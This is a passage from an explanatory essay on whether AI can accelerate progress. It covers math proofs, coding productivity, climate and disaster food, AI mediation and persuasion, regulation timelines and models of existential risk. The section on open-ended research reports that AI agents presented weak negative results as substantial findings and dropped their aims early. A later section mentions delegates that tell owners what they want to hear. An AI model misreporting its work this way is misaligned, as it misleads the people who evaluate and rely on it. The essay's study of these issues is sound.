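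As many as 10,000 copies of the system worked on the problem at once and found the proof in about 88 hours. According to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?*, OpenAI needed another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step, and check it. The Clay Mathematics Institute will award its million-dollar prize for the problem only after a proof has been in print for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize, and nobody has to wait two years before building on the proof. But if acceptance did take two years, the 105 hours spent finding and checking the proof would be less than 1% of the total time.

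The 88 hours may also leave out earlier human work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's software. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI says its researchers and AI agents did not see the pair's work before its release, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. The Pioneer adds that OpenAI had set the system all six of the Clay Institute's unsolved problems, so it apparently failed to solve the other five.

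On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, up from the ten results it had announced in August in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. OpenAI had started to extend these trials because its models had reached the top of its existing mathematics tests. The 372 families equal about 9% of the problems set, but this is only a rough guide to the success rate because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant and one family may answer several problems.

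Nobody yet knows how many of the 722 manuscripts are correct. OpenAI has published Lean versions of many of the proofs, and it accepts that some of the others may contain errors. It consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about how to publish the results, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the panel has not endorsed them, and that experts can take months or years to check a major result. OpenAI has also not released the prompts or the computing time for each problem. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat the claim that a single AI agent solved these problems in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the work.

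Lean removes much of the doubt where OpenAI has used it, because a proof with a gap will not pass. People still have to confirm that the statement the computer checked is the question mathematicians meant to ask. They also have to understand the proof before they can do much with it. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the panel called the release the start of a process and said people need time to fit the work into what they already know.

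Some of the advances may also be less original than they look. Scientific American examined an earlier result from Astra, an OpenAI model, and found that its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. The magazine credited the model with superhuman patience in combining them rather than with deep insight. Patience could be enough to solve urgent problems. If Amodei is right that important discoveries remain unfinished in the scientific literature, as CRISPR once did, then biology needs a system that tirelessly combines published ideas.

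### Software

Programmers adopted AI earlier than most professions, and they leave detailed records of their work. In June 2025 the head of technology at a software company told several hundred programmers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests per programmer. A pull request is a set of changes submitted for colleagues to check before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's programmers from January 2024 to April 2026.

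The company reached its target. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. But AI probably caused only part of the increase. He and colleagues compared the change in developers' output after they adopted AI with their coworkers' output in the same months, and their main estimate was a gain of 46%. Two stricter methods put the average gain after adoption at only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with practice.

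The extra code went to the same reviewers, and each of them had about twice as much to check. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work. The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes afterwards, so there was no sudden drop in quality, but that measure misses slower damage such as code that nobody understands. The study also does not show how much the extra code was worth.

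*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a working paper that has not yet been peer reviewed, examines later stages of the process. It studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matches each one who started using AI with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of AI tools that complete a line of code, tools that write code alongside the developer, and tools that work alone.

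| What the researchers counted | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gains shrink at every stage between writing code and releasing a product. Amdahl's law offers a rough explanation, which is that the stages that don't speed up limit the overall gain. If writing code became 17.3 times faster and releases rose only 1.3-fold, writing code would originally have been about a quarter of the work, and making it instantaneous would hardly have raised releases further. The comparison is loose because lines of code measure volume rather than speed, and some of the tools also help with later stages.

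Demirer and colleagues measure the same effect with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, so if AI's output becomes 1% cheaper relative to human effort, developers use only about 0.25% more of it per hour of human work. When the elasticity is below 1, even an unlimited supply of AI code produces a limited amount of finished software.

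Demirer and colleagues tracked four large app stores and found that new apps had become more common since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the stores. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, but we can't tell which from the data.

Earlier tools achieved even less. Data on 160,000 developers in *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) suggest that AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions in the United States, while total code contributions rose by only 3.6%. The gains have grown as the tools improved, and they may grow further if AI becomes reliable enough that people can safely stop checking its work. For now, these studies suggest that how much AI writes is a poor measure of how much it helps solve problems.

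### Open-ended research

A mathematician knows what counts as a proof, and a programmer can run a program to see whether it works. In much other research, it is less clear what counts as a solution, because scientists have to choose a question, decide what evidence would answer it, and recognise when an approach has failed.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this using the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so AI agents could not look up the answers. Each question went to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, which had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and internet access. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as they would any conference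 submission.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed, scoring two and one out of six. The agents proposed ideas much like those of the original researchers, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. They finished early, with less than half of the $3,000 spent, although their papers did not meet their own standards.

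Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues retried one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models on more papers.

AI solved a famous problem in mathematics in September, though it could not write an acceptable conference paper a few months earlier. The system that solved the problem was newer and used millions of dollars of computing power, which may explain part of the difference. But the tasks also differ. Protein structure suited AI partly because the system had a clear quantity to aim for, and a proof checker provides similar guidance in mathematics by detecting errors. Kirgis's agents had nothing so definite to guide them, and neither would a system looking for a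 way to keep a food supply going after a volcanic winter.

The failures also expose a weakness in MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast, which estimates the growth of AI research largely from the number of copies that companies can run. If every copy gives up on the hard part of a question within ten hours, running a thousand of them may not help. Their forecast of a century of progress in a decade assumes that AI has already become as good as people at nearly all the thinking in research, so the 2026 results don't refute it. But the results suggest that judgement could be the last research skill AI acquires, and that until then its lack of judgement will limit the pace of research, as slow experiments do.

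The agents were better at recognising bad research than at improving it. They asked AI reviewers for feedback over dozens of rounds, and those reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later raised. The agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents usually responded to the feedback by adding caveats to the paper and carrying on as before. A developer could use AI reviewers to pick the best of a thousand attempts, as Lean picks out valid proofs, but that works only if at least one attempt is good.

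## Can solutions be put into practice in time?

Climate change is a good test of how long it takes to put solutions into practice, because many solutions to it already exist. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. The IEA expects almost half of the emissions cuts on the way to net zero by 2050 to come from technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations. The rest must come from things people can already buy, such as solar panels and electric cars.

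AI can help develop technologies that are still unfinished. Google DeepMind's GNoME system has proposed more than two million crystal structures, over 45 times as many as scientists had previously identified, and some may lead to better batteries or solar cells. But chemists still have to make each promising crystal, engineers have to test whether it lasts through years of use, and a company has to risk money on building a factory.

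AI can also help people get more out of equipment they already have. DeepMind found that machine learning could raise the economic value of wind power by 20%, because grid operators who can predict tomorrow's wind need less power on standby. Google's Flood Hub forecasts floods up to five days ahead and sends alerts in more than 80 countries. Gains like these can come quickly because software doesn't require construction. But grid software can't deliver power where there are no power lines, and flood warnings are little use to families who have no way to leave.

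Waiting for equipment can also delay construction. The IEA found that manufacturers' backlogs of orders for power transformers, which every growing grid needs, increased between 2020 and 2024. Money is also scarce where it would do the most good. Africa has about 60% of the world's best solar resources, but in 2023 it received less than 2% of the world's investment in clean energy. Engineers know how to build solar farms there, but investors often stay away because they consider the risk high and have little information to judge it by. Stern and colleagues suggest that AI could combine the records of past projects into better estimates of risk. That would make loans cheaper only where lenders have overestimated the risk.

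### How much could AI cut emissions?

The IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimates how much energy and carbon dioxide existing AI tools could save if they were widely adopted in factories, vehicles and buildings. Most of the savings come from small improvements to ordinary activities. Better control of heating and air conditioning saves around 10% of the energy they use, and better routes and driving make vehicles 5–10% more efficient. The report's chapter *AI and climate change* puts the total at 1,400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, which is about 5% of energy-related emissions according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). The IEA left out any breakthroughs AI might bring.

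Stern and colleagues estimate a much larger figure, 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. They also count other greenhouse gases, converting each into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. The two estimates cover different activities and overlap mainly in road transport, so neither is much of a check on the other.

| Sector | Emissions in 2023 (billion tonnes) | Saving in 2035 (billion tonnes) | Main change required |
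|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 15.3 | 1.8 | Solar and wind farms deliver up to 20% more electricity from the same capacity |
| Meat and dairy | 8.7 | 0.9–3.0 | Alternative proteins win 18–50% of the market, instead of 8–14% |
| Cars and other light vehicles | 3.2 | 0.5–0.6 | People share vehicles more and buy more electric ones |

To estimate how many people would adopt a product, Stern and colleagues rated it on price, appeal and ease of access, each on a five-point scale. They matched each of the 125 possible combinations of ratings to a point on an S-shaped curve, based on how similar technologies had spread in the past, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the market filled up. The researchers then judged what the ratings would be in 2035 with and without AI, and read the difference in sales off the curve.

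The result therefore depends heavily on judgements of how far AI would improve each rating. At the top of the range, more than half of the total saving comes from people giving up meat and dairy. For that to happen, AI has to help make alternatives in every category that taste better than the originals and cost no more. AI may well find a suitable protein, but farmers and their political allies could still resist the change, and many people like their food as it is.

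The power figure also looks optimistic, because better forecasting doesn't increase the amount of sunlight. For the whole 20% gain to come from electricity that would otherwise be wasted, grids would have to be wasting at least a sixth of what solar and wind farms could produce. Better maintenance and better-positioned turbines could supply part of the gain, but much of the rest would require new power lines and batteries.

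Stern and colleagues criticise earlier estimates by Microsoft with PwC and by Google with Boston Consulting Group, because companies selling AI produced them without peer review or full details of their methods. Their own article describes its method at length, but Systemiq, the consultancy where most of them work, holds the data, which are not openly available. Their baseline assumes that governments carry out their announced climate pledges, so AI's savings come on top of promises that governments may not keep.

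Both estimates describe what could happen if people adopted the tools. The IEA writes that there is "currently no momentum" to ensure adoption, and that the effect could be marginal even in 2035. It lists obstacles such as missing data, a shortage of skills, regulation and social resistance. IEA analysts writing in RiEnergia report that only 2% of the money raised by energy start-ups has gone to companies that focus on AI. An article summarised by illuminem, a sustainability website, compares the promised savings to an overhyped carbon offset, in which a company emits now and points to reductions that may happen elsewhere.

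Meanwhile, data centres are already causing emissions. They used 415 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024 and 485 in 2025, an increase of 17%. The IEA's 2025 report put the resulting emissions at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.5% of all emissions from burning fuel. That includes every kind of computing, so AI accounts for only part of it.

The potential savings are still much larger than the emissions. In the IEA's fastest-growth scenario, the full savings of 1,400 million tonnes would be three times what data centres emit in 2035, so a third of the savings would be enough to offset those emissions. Stern and colleagues expect data centres to emit 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes by then, also well below the savings they estimate.

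Neither calculation includes the rebound effect, in which people use more of something because it has become cheaper or easier. For example, passengers might switch from trains to self-driving cars. Stern and colleagues also leave out AI's help to polluting industries, which was Heinberg's main worry. Even if AI cuts more emissions than it causes, the IEA's analysts think its savings would fall far short of what climate targets require. In Stern and colleagues' higher estimates, AI would close about 36% of the emissions gap in 2035 between their baseline and an ambitious path for the three sectors.

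### Food without sunlight

Climate change allows decades for construction. A large nuclear war or volcanic eruption, however, could put enough soot or sulphur high in the atmosphere to block sunlight and ruin harvests for years, while the world's food stocks would last for months. In *Global food insecurity and famine* (2022), Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated that more than five billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia.

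Researchers at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) study foods that people could produce in such conditions. They have already identified many, including seaweed, protein from bacteria that feed on hydrogen or natural gas, sugar made from wood in converted paper mills, and hardy crops moved to places that are still warm enough.

Seaweed is among the food sources that could be expanded fastest after a nuclear war. In *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War* (2024), Jehn and colleagues simulated its growth under a darkened sky and found that tropical seas could still support it. They calculated that farms could produce the equivalent of 45% of humanity's food needs within 9 to 14 months. Seaweed contains so much iodine that people could eat only part of the harvest directly, and much of it would feed animals or replace crops grown for biofuel. The farms would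 also need vast amounts of rope and many boats.

Bacterial protein is more nutritious but slower to produce, because each plant needs specialised equipment. García Martínez and colleagues (2021) estimated that plants making it from hydrogen could meet only 3–10% of the world's protein needs by the end of the first year, even if crews worked around the clock to build them.

AI might design a simpler factory or find a strain of bacteria that grows faster. But people starving in the tenth month of a volcanic winter would need finished factories, so the most valuable work would be to build trial plants, store seed stock and agree on emergency plans beforehand. Governments have little incentive to pay for equipment they hope never to use. They might also keep food for their own citizens, as India and Vietnam did when they restricted rice exports as prices rose in 2007 and 2008. A landlocked country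 would then depend on its neighbours' willingness to sell.

### Can a machine help people agree?

If agreement is often what is missing, AI might help people reach it. A group led by Google DeepMind tested this idea with a system called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free and reasonable discussion could lead to agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the group's experiments with 5,734 people in Britain.

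Participants worked in small groups, usually of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each privately wrote a paragraph giving their opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used the predicted rankings to run a simulated election and showed the group the winning statements. The members voted on these and wrote criticisms of their favourite, and the system used the criticisms to revise it.

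In one experiment, a member of each group also wrote statements and earned a bonus for any that the others preferred. Participants chose the AI's statement 56% of the time. These human mediators had some training but weren't professionals, and they couldn't revise their statements after criticism, so the result doesn't show that AI is better than an experienced mediator. The AI was faster, taking seconds instead of minutes.

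The discussions also changed some minds. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, and this gap widened by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not move closer together. Minorities made up 29% of the average divided group and had 29% of the influence on the first statement, then rather more on the revised one.

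Tessler and colleagues repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. They found some evidence that opinions moved in a common direction on five of nine topics, but opinions on Brexit didn't move at all. Support for reaching net zero rose from 75% to 80%, although the evidence for that change was weak. Three-quarters of participants already supported the goal before the exercise, which suggests opposition to the goal itself is not the main obstacle.

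The participants in these experiments had nothing at stake. A group can endorse a statement that Britain should cut emissions while protecting jobs, and then divide bitterly over which factory should close. The machine also can't check facts, so its statements may repeat the group's mistakes.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) later tested language models as facilitators in conversations where groups of three divided a real donation budget between charities. The two studies had 879 participants and $7,200 at stake. The models did not significantly improve agreement, and some people still dominated the discussion as much as before. Yet participants consistently preferred to have the AI there, even though it measurably steered their decisions. People's satisfaction with an AI mediator is therefore poor evidence that it has helped them.

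The Habermas Machine wrote statements for people who never spoke to one another, while the facilitators joined a live conversation. Mediation may work better when people can think alone, but that limits how widely it can be used, because participants still have to read, write and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) presents this effort as the main bottleneck and explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. Delegation would save a lot of time, but someone who took no part in reaching a compromise may feel little obligation to accept it.

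Some critics reject the aim of maximising agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews work by Volpe, who argues that Habermas never wanted discussion to be steered towards consensus. In practice, a statement vague enough for everyone to sign may also hide a disagreement that people need to settle before they can act.

### Better bargains and better forecasts

Countries negotiating over emissions need more than a shared statement, because each gains if the others make most of the cuts. Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill and Moorhouse work, has proposed tools for this kind of problem in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. Each side would have an AI delegate that learns what that side wants. The delegates would communicate through a neutral system that looks for a deal all sides would accept and keeps each side's secrets from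 the others.

Such a system could find trades that tired human negotiators miss. For example, one country might be willing to close its coal plants early in return for cheap loans that another could easily afford. Cheap monitoring might help even more, since governments are more willing to make promises when they can check whether others keep theirs. Companies already use AI with satellite images to find methane leaking from oil and gas equipment.

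But a government that could cut emissions by 30% may still tell the mediator that 20% is its limit, hoping that others will make up the difference. Forethought acknowledges that mathematical results show no system can completely prevent this kind of bluffing. It also says that nobody can yet make the system secure enough for high-stakes negotiations, or ensure that a delegate pursues its owner's real interests instead of telling the owner what they want to hear. Even if the tools work, those that help countries make treaties could also help companies fix prices or officers plan a coup.

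Forethought's *Design sketches* (February 2026) describes tools for anticipating problems. One would be as easy to use as a search engine and would answer questions about the future as accurately as a superforecaster, a person who consistently beats others in forecasting tournaments. Forethought judges that current AI systems are comparable to strong human forecasters. Developers can improve these systems further because they can eventually check each forecast against what happened.

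Language models' confidence is less dependable. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Language models are well calibrated only some of the time, and they often fail to detect when a question is unlike anything in their training. This matters most for disasters such as nuclear war, which offer few or no past cases to learn from.

Forethought also proposes automating scenario planning, in which officials work through how a crisis might unfold. An AI system could run a scenario hundreds of times and pick out the decisions that changed the outcome. A reader with experience of such exercises objected in a comment on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* that much of the exercises' value comes from getting the right people to think about the future together. Officials who are handed a list of options may be less able to improvise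 when something not on the list happens.

Even an excellent forecast may change little. Governments have had good warnings about global warming for decades, and the cost of acting on them has been a bigger obstacle than doubt about their accuracy.

### When AI takes a side

A tool that helps people understand one another can also help one side win. Christopher Summerfield, one of the researchers behind the Habermas Machine, later worked on *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study of four experiments involving 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again.

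The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did. After 43 of the debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, it still beat them by about four points.

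The AI's advantage disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. Across the different kinds of persuader, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People mostly couldn't tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

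AI also persuaded people to give money. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p, and AI raised it by about 21p.

A government could use AI to persuade people to support a power line or a vaccine, but opponents could use it too. If both sides have equally good systems, the outcome may depend on who can reach more people, or on which arguments the AI companies allow their models to make. Accurate claims persuade about as well as false ones, so honesty doesn't put a campaign at a disadvantage, but it helps only if somebody checks the other side's claims.

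AI's persuasive effect fades with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Brief persuasion could therefore decide a referendum next week, but it's less useful for a programme that needs voters' support for 20 years. The people in the study had also agreed to talk to the AI, whereas voters at home can close the chat window.

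### The pace of institutions

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, an essay about the Habermas Machine, opens with a 20-year effort to reform how the US allocates donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, Americans began to complain that the system was unfair. Patients, doctors and others affected took part in repeated rounds of public consultation, and eventually produced a widely praised formula that weighs ten factors. An AI mediator could have summarised each round of comments in seconds, but that would have saved little time if most of the delay came from arranging the consultations and getting officials to act on them.

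AI may also give officials more to deal with. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expects AI to allow structured discussions among tens of thousands of people instead of dozens. He argues that democratic institutions cannot yet govern such discussions properly. If a ministry can consult 50,000 people in a weekend but takes two years to draft a law, the law will be better informed but will not arrive much sooner.

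The European Union's AI Act shows how long the later stages can take. The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. Companies were supposed to start meeting its main requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, in August 2026. But the technical standards describing how to comply weren't ready. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a law that took effect on 27 July postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

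Delay can be sensible, since a rule may not protect anyone if nobody knows how to follow it. AI could help by drafting the standards, but companies and national bodies would still have to agree on them. Under the new timetable, the earliest of the postponed requirements will take effect more than six and a half years after the Commission's proposal. If technology advanced as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast, about 67 years of progress at the old rate would happen in that time. The EU can move faster when a deadline is close. It proposed and passed the postponement in only about eight months.

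## Does moving faster lower the total risk?

Some economists argue that faster progress makes humanity safer, although it sounds dangerous if technology can advance by 67 years while the EU brings one set of rules into force. They reason that people already live with technology that could destroy them, and the sooner they get past this period, the less time they spend exposed.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) turned this idea into a mathematical model in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Philip Trammell is an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI employee who now runs an investment firm. The model covers only existential catastrophes that people cause, so its results don't apply to asteroids or to collapses from which a society could recover.

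The answer depends largely on whether the danger comes from staying at a given level of technology (state risk) or from introducing a new one (transition risk). While countries keep nuclear missiles ready to launch, for example, every year brings some chance of nuclear war, even if nobody invents anything new. An example of a possible transition risk comes from 1945, when physicists checked whether the first atomic bomb test could set fire to the atmosphere. If it could have, delaying the test by ten years would not have made it safer unless physicists had learned something in the meantime.

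### Less time in each dangerous state

Suppose that all the danger is state risk, so the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. The time a society spends at each level is one divided by its speed of progress there, so we can add up the danger level by level instead of year by year:

cumulative risk = ∫ hazard(A) / speed(A) dA

Faster progress makes every term smaller. For example, suppose civilisation must pass through three stages before it is safe, with illustrative hazard rates of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.05% a year. If each stage lasts 50 years, the cumulative risk is 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.025 = 0.225, and the chance of survival is about 80%. Moving twice as fast halves the cumulative risk and raises the chance of survival to 89%.

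The faster society would seem more dangerous to the people living in it. They would enter the worst stage after 25 years instead of 50, and by year 50 they would have had about a 10% chance of destroying themselves, compared with 5% in the slower society. The slower society's cumulative risk exceeds theirs only after about 70 years. Concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow technology down, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth*, their slides for a January 2025 conference.

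To lower the total risk, moving faster early on must also not slow progress later. If civilisation spends only 25 years in the first stage but then 75 in the second, the total time is still 150 years, and the chance of survival falls from 80% to 76%. AI could have this effect if it quickly produced dangerous inventions and then ran into the bottlenecks that slow down vaccines, factories and power lines.

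A hazard rate that never falls towards zero makes catastrophe certain at any speed. If the hazard rate does fall, but slowly, a permanent increase in speed may save a society that would otherwise be doomed. For example, suppose the hazard rate halves whenever technology doubles. If technology grows in proportion to time, the cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain, but if it grows with the square of time, the cumulative risk is finite and humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely.

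### Will richer societies buy more safety?

Nothing so far gives any reason to think that more advanced technology will be safer. Nuclear weapons and genetic engineering suggest the opposite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a government that can make people safer by giving up some consumption, either by banning risky products or by paying for things like early detection of pandemics. Their simulation uses this formula:

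hazard = c × A × x²

Here c is a constant, A is the level of technology and also the most that people could consume, and x is the share of that amount they actually consume. If the government does nothing, doubling technology doubles the hazard rate. But if people kept their old standard of living and gave up the extra consumption that the new technology allows, x would halve and the hazard rate would be 2 × (½)² = ½ of what it was before.

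A poor society would probably choose consumption over safety. As people grow richer, an extra pound matters less to them and they have better lives to lose, so they will pay more for safety. The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop. Others have applied the idea to pollution.

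Aschenbrenner made a version of this argument alone in 2020. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) summarises it, growth makes each year more dangerous, but people may face fewer dangerous years because they become rich enough to switch their efforts to safety sooner. In the 2024 model, growth has another benefit. People who expect to be much richer have more to protect, so a sensible government becomes more careful even before they get richer.

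The hazard rate falls fast enough for long-term survival only if doubling people's consumption cuts the value they get from an extra pound by more than half. In the simulation, the cut is about 65%, a standard assumption in economics.

### What a ten-year leap is worth

The simulation starts in about 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2% a year, and the present-day hazard rate is 0.1% a year, the figure the economist Nicholas Stern used in his 2007 review of climate change. The hazard rate keeps rising for another 25 years or so and then declines. In the simulation, humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe from today onwards.

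Trammell and Aschenbrenner then suppose that technology jumps forward by ten years overnight. Humanity skips the danger of those ten years, which comes to

0.001 × ∫₀¹⁰ e^(0.02t) dt ≈ 0.011

and its chance of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points.

That is a small gain because most of the danger lies further ahead. A 65% chance of survival corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 0.43, and the leap removes only a fortieth of it. In the long run, the simulated hazard rate falls by just 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. A permanent increase in speed would reduce the risk much more. If growth doubled for good, the paper's formulas imply that cumulative risk would fall by at least half, raising the chance of survival to 81% or more.

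The 65% is an illustration rather than a forecast, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the numbers partly to make their graph clear. Their model also assumes a government willing to sacrifice a great deal of consumption for safety. Their formulas imply that a century after the hazard rate peaks, people will be giving up at least 70% of what they could consume. They would still be getting richer, but no government has ever persuaded its people to live on less than a third of what they could consume.

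### When protection keeps to the calendar

The argument also assumes that everything affecting the danger speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which it doesn't. Technology makes the world more dangerous, while policies and safety tools make it less dangerous, but these improve at a fixed pace that faster technology can't change. With a factor of 0.1 added for illustration, the hazard rate after t years is

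hazard = 0.1 × (1 + t)^k × (1 + t)^(−2)

The first of the two powers of (1 + t) represents the danger from technology, and a larger k means faster progress. The second represents the protection, which depends only on how much time has passed. When k is below 1, the cumulative risk is 0.1 / (1 − k). When k is 1 or more, it is infinite.

The table compares this with a world in which protection improves with technology instead. Protection there improves at the pace that makes the chance of survival the same in both worlds when k is 0.5.

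| Speed of progress, k | Survival if protection follows the calendar | Survival if protection follows technology |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82% | 82% |
| 0.8 | 61% | 93% |
| 0.95 | 14% | 95% |
| 1 | 0% | 95% |

The same acceleration makes indefinite survival nearly certain in one world and impossible in the other. In the calendar world, the hazard rate falls every year even when k is 1, but too slowly for the total hazard to stay finite. Humanity would still have about a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 years.

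Some real protections, such as better vaccine designs and better sensors, come from technology, so faster progress brings them sooner. Others, such as trust between rival governments and the institutions that write and enforce rules, take years to build however good the technology is. AI has so far sped up mathematics and software far more than clinical trials, construction or diplomacy. A burst of progress from AI would therefore resemble the acceleration in the counterexample more than the balanced acceleration in the main model.

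This limits how far people can use the paper to argue for faster AI. James Pethokoukis, in Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, discusses the paper at length and ends by warning policymakers that slowing AI progress may be "the biggest risk of all". But the paper's main result is about speeding up all technology at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. They add that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, because strict regulation is one of the main ways growth makes their simulated world safer.

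A participant in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an online discussion, objected that rushing might be a mistake if the worst danger still lies ahead and is very great. If the danger is pure state risk and people can't change it, they have to pass through the most dangerous period anyway, and the greater the danger, the more valuable it is to get through quickly. The objection holds if people can use the extra time gained by going slowly to make that period less dangerous.

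In the simulation, a ten-year leap lowers the cumulative risk by only 0.011, to about 0.42. If arriving ten years early left people less prepared, so that all later dangers were just 3% greater, the leap would do more harm than good.

### Dangers that come from the change itself

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are harmless, but a black one would destroy civilisation. If the risk of each draw doesn't depend on how quickly people make it, drawing faster brings the danger sooner but doesn't change the total risk.

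To cover this case, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress, raised to a power that they call ζ (zeta). Leaving out policy and the level of technology, their formula is

hazard = c × speed^ζ

A faster society has a higher hazard rate but needs less time to make the same progress, so its total risk is proportional to speed^(ζ − 1). Faster progress therefore lowers total risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1. The table shows the effect of making progress ten times faster. The example uses a total risk of 0.10 for the same progress at normal speed, which gives about a 90% chance of survival.

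| Exponent ζ | Hazard rate at ten times the speed | Total danger from the same progress | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | One-tenth | 99% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times higher | About a third | 97% |
| 1 | 10 times higher | Unchanged | 90% |
| 2 | 100 times higher | 10 times greater | 37% |

Nobody has measured ζ, and it probably differs between technologies. It could be above 1 where people learn from each experiment how to make the next one safer, because running all the experiments at once prevents that learning. It could be below 1 where several projects share a dangerous step, such as one shipment of a deadly virus that supplies ten laboratories.

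A careful government makes speed less dangerous. When several risky projects run at the same time, spending on safety protects people against all of them, so the government has more reason to spend. With the numbers from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, and once the government has started making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total danger as long as ζ is below 5, rather than below 1. But they warn that their formula exaggerates this effect. Testing wastewater for new viruses protects people against every laboratory at once, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

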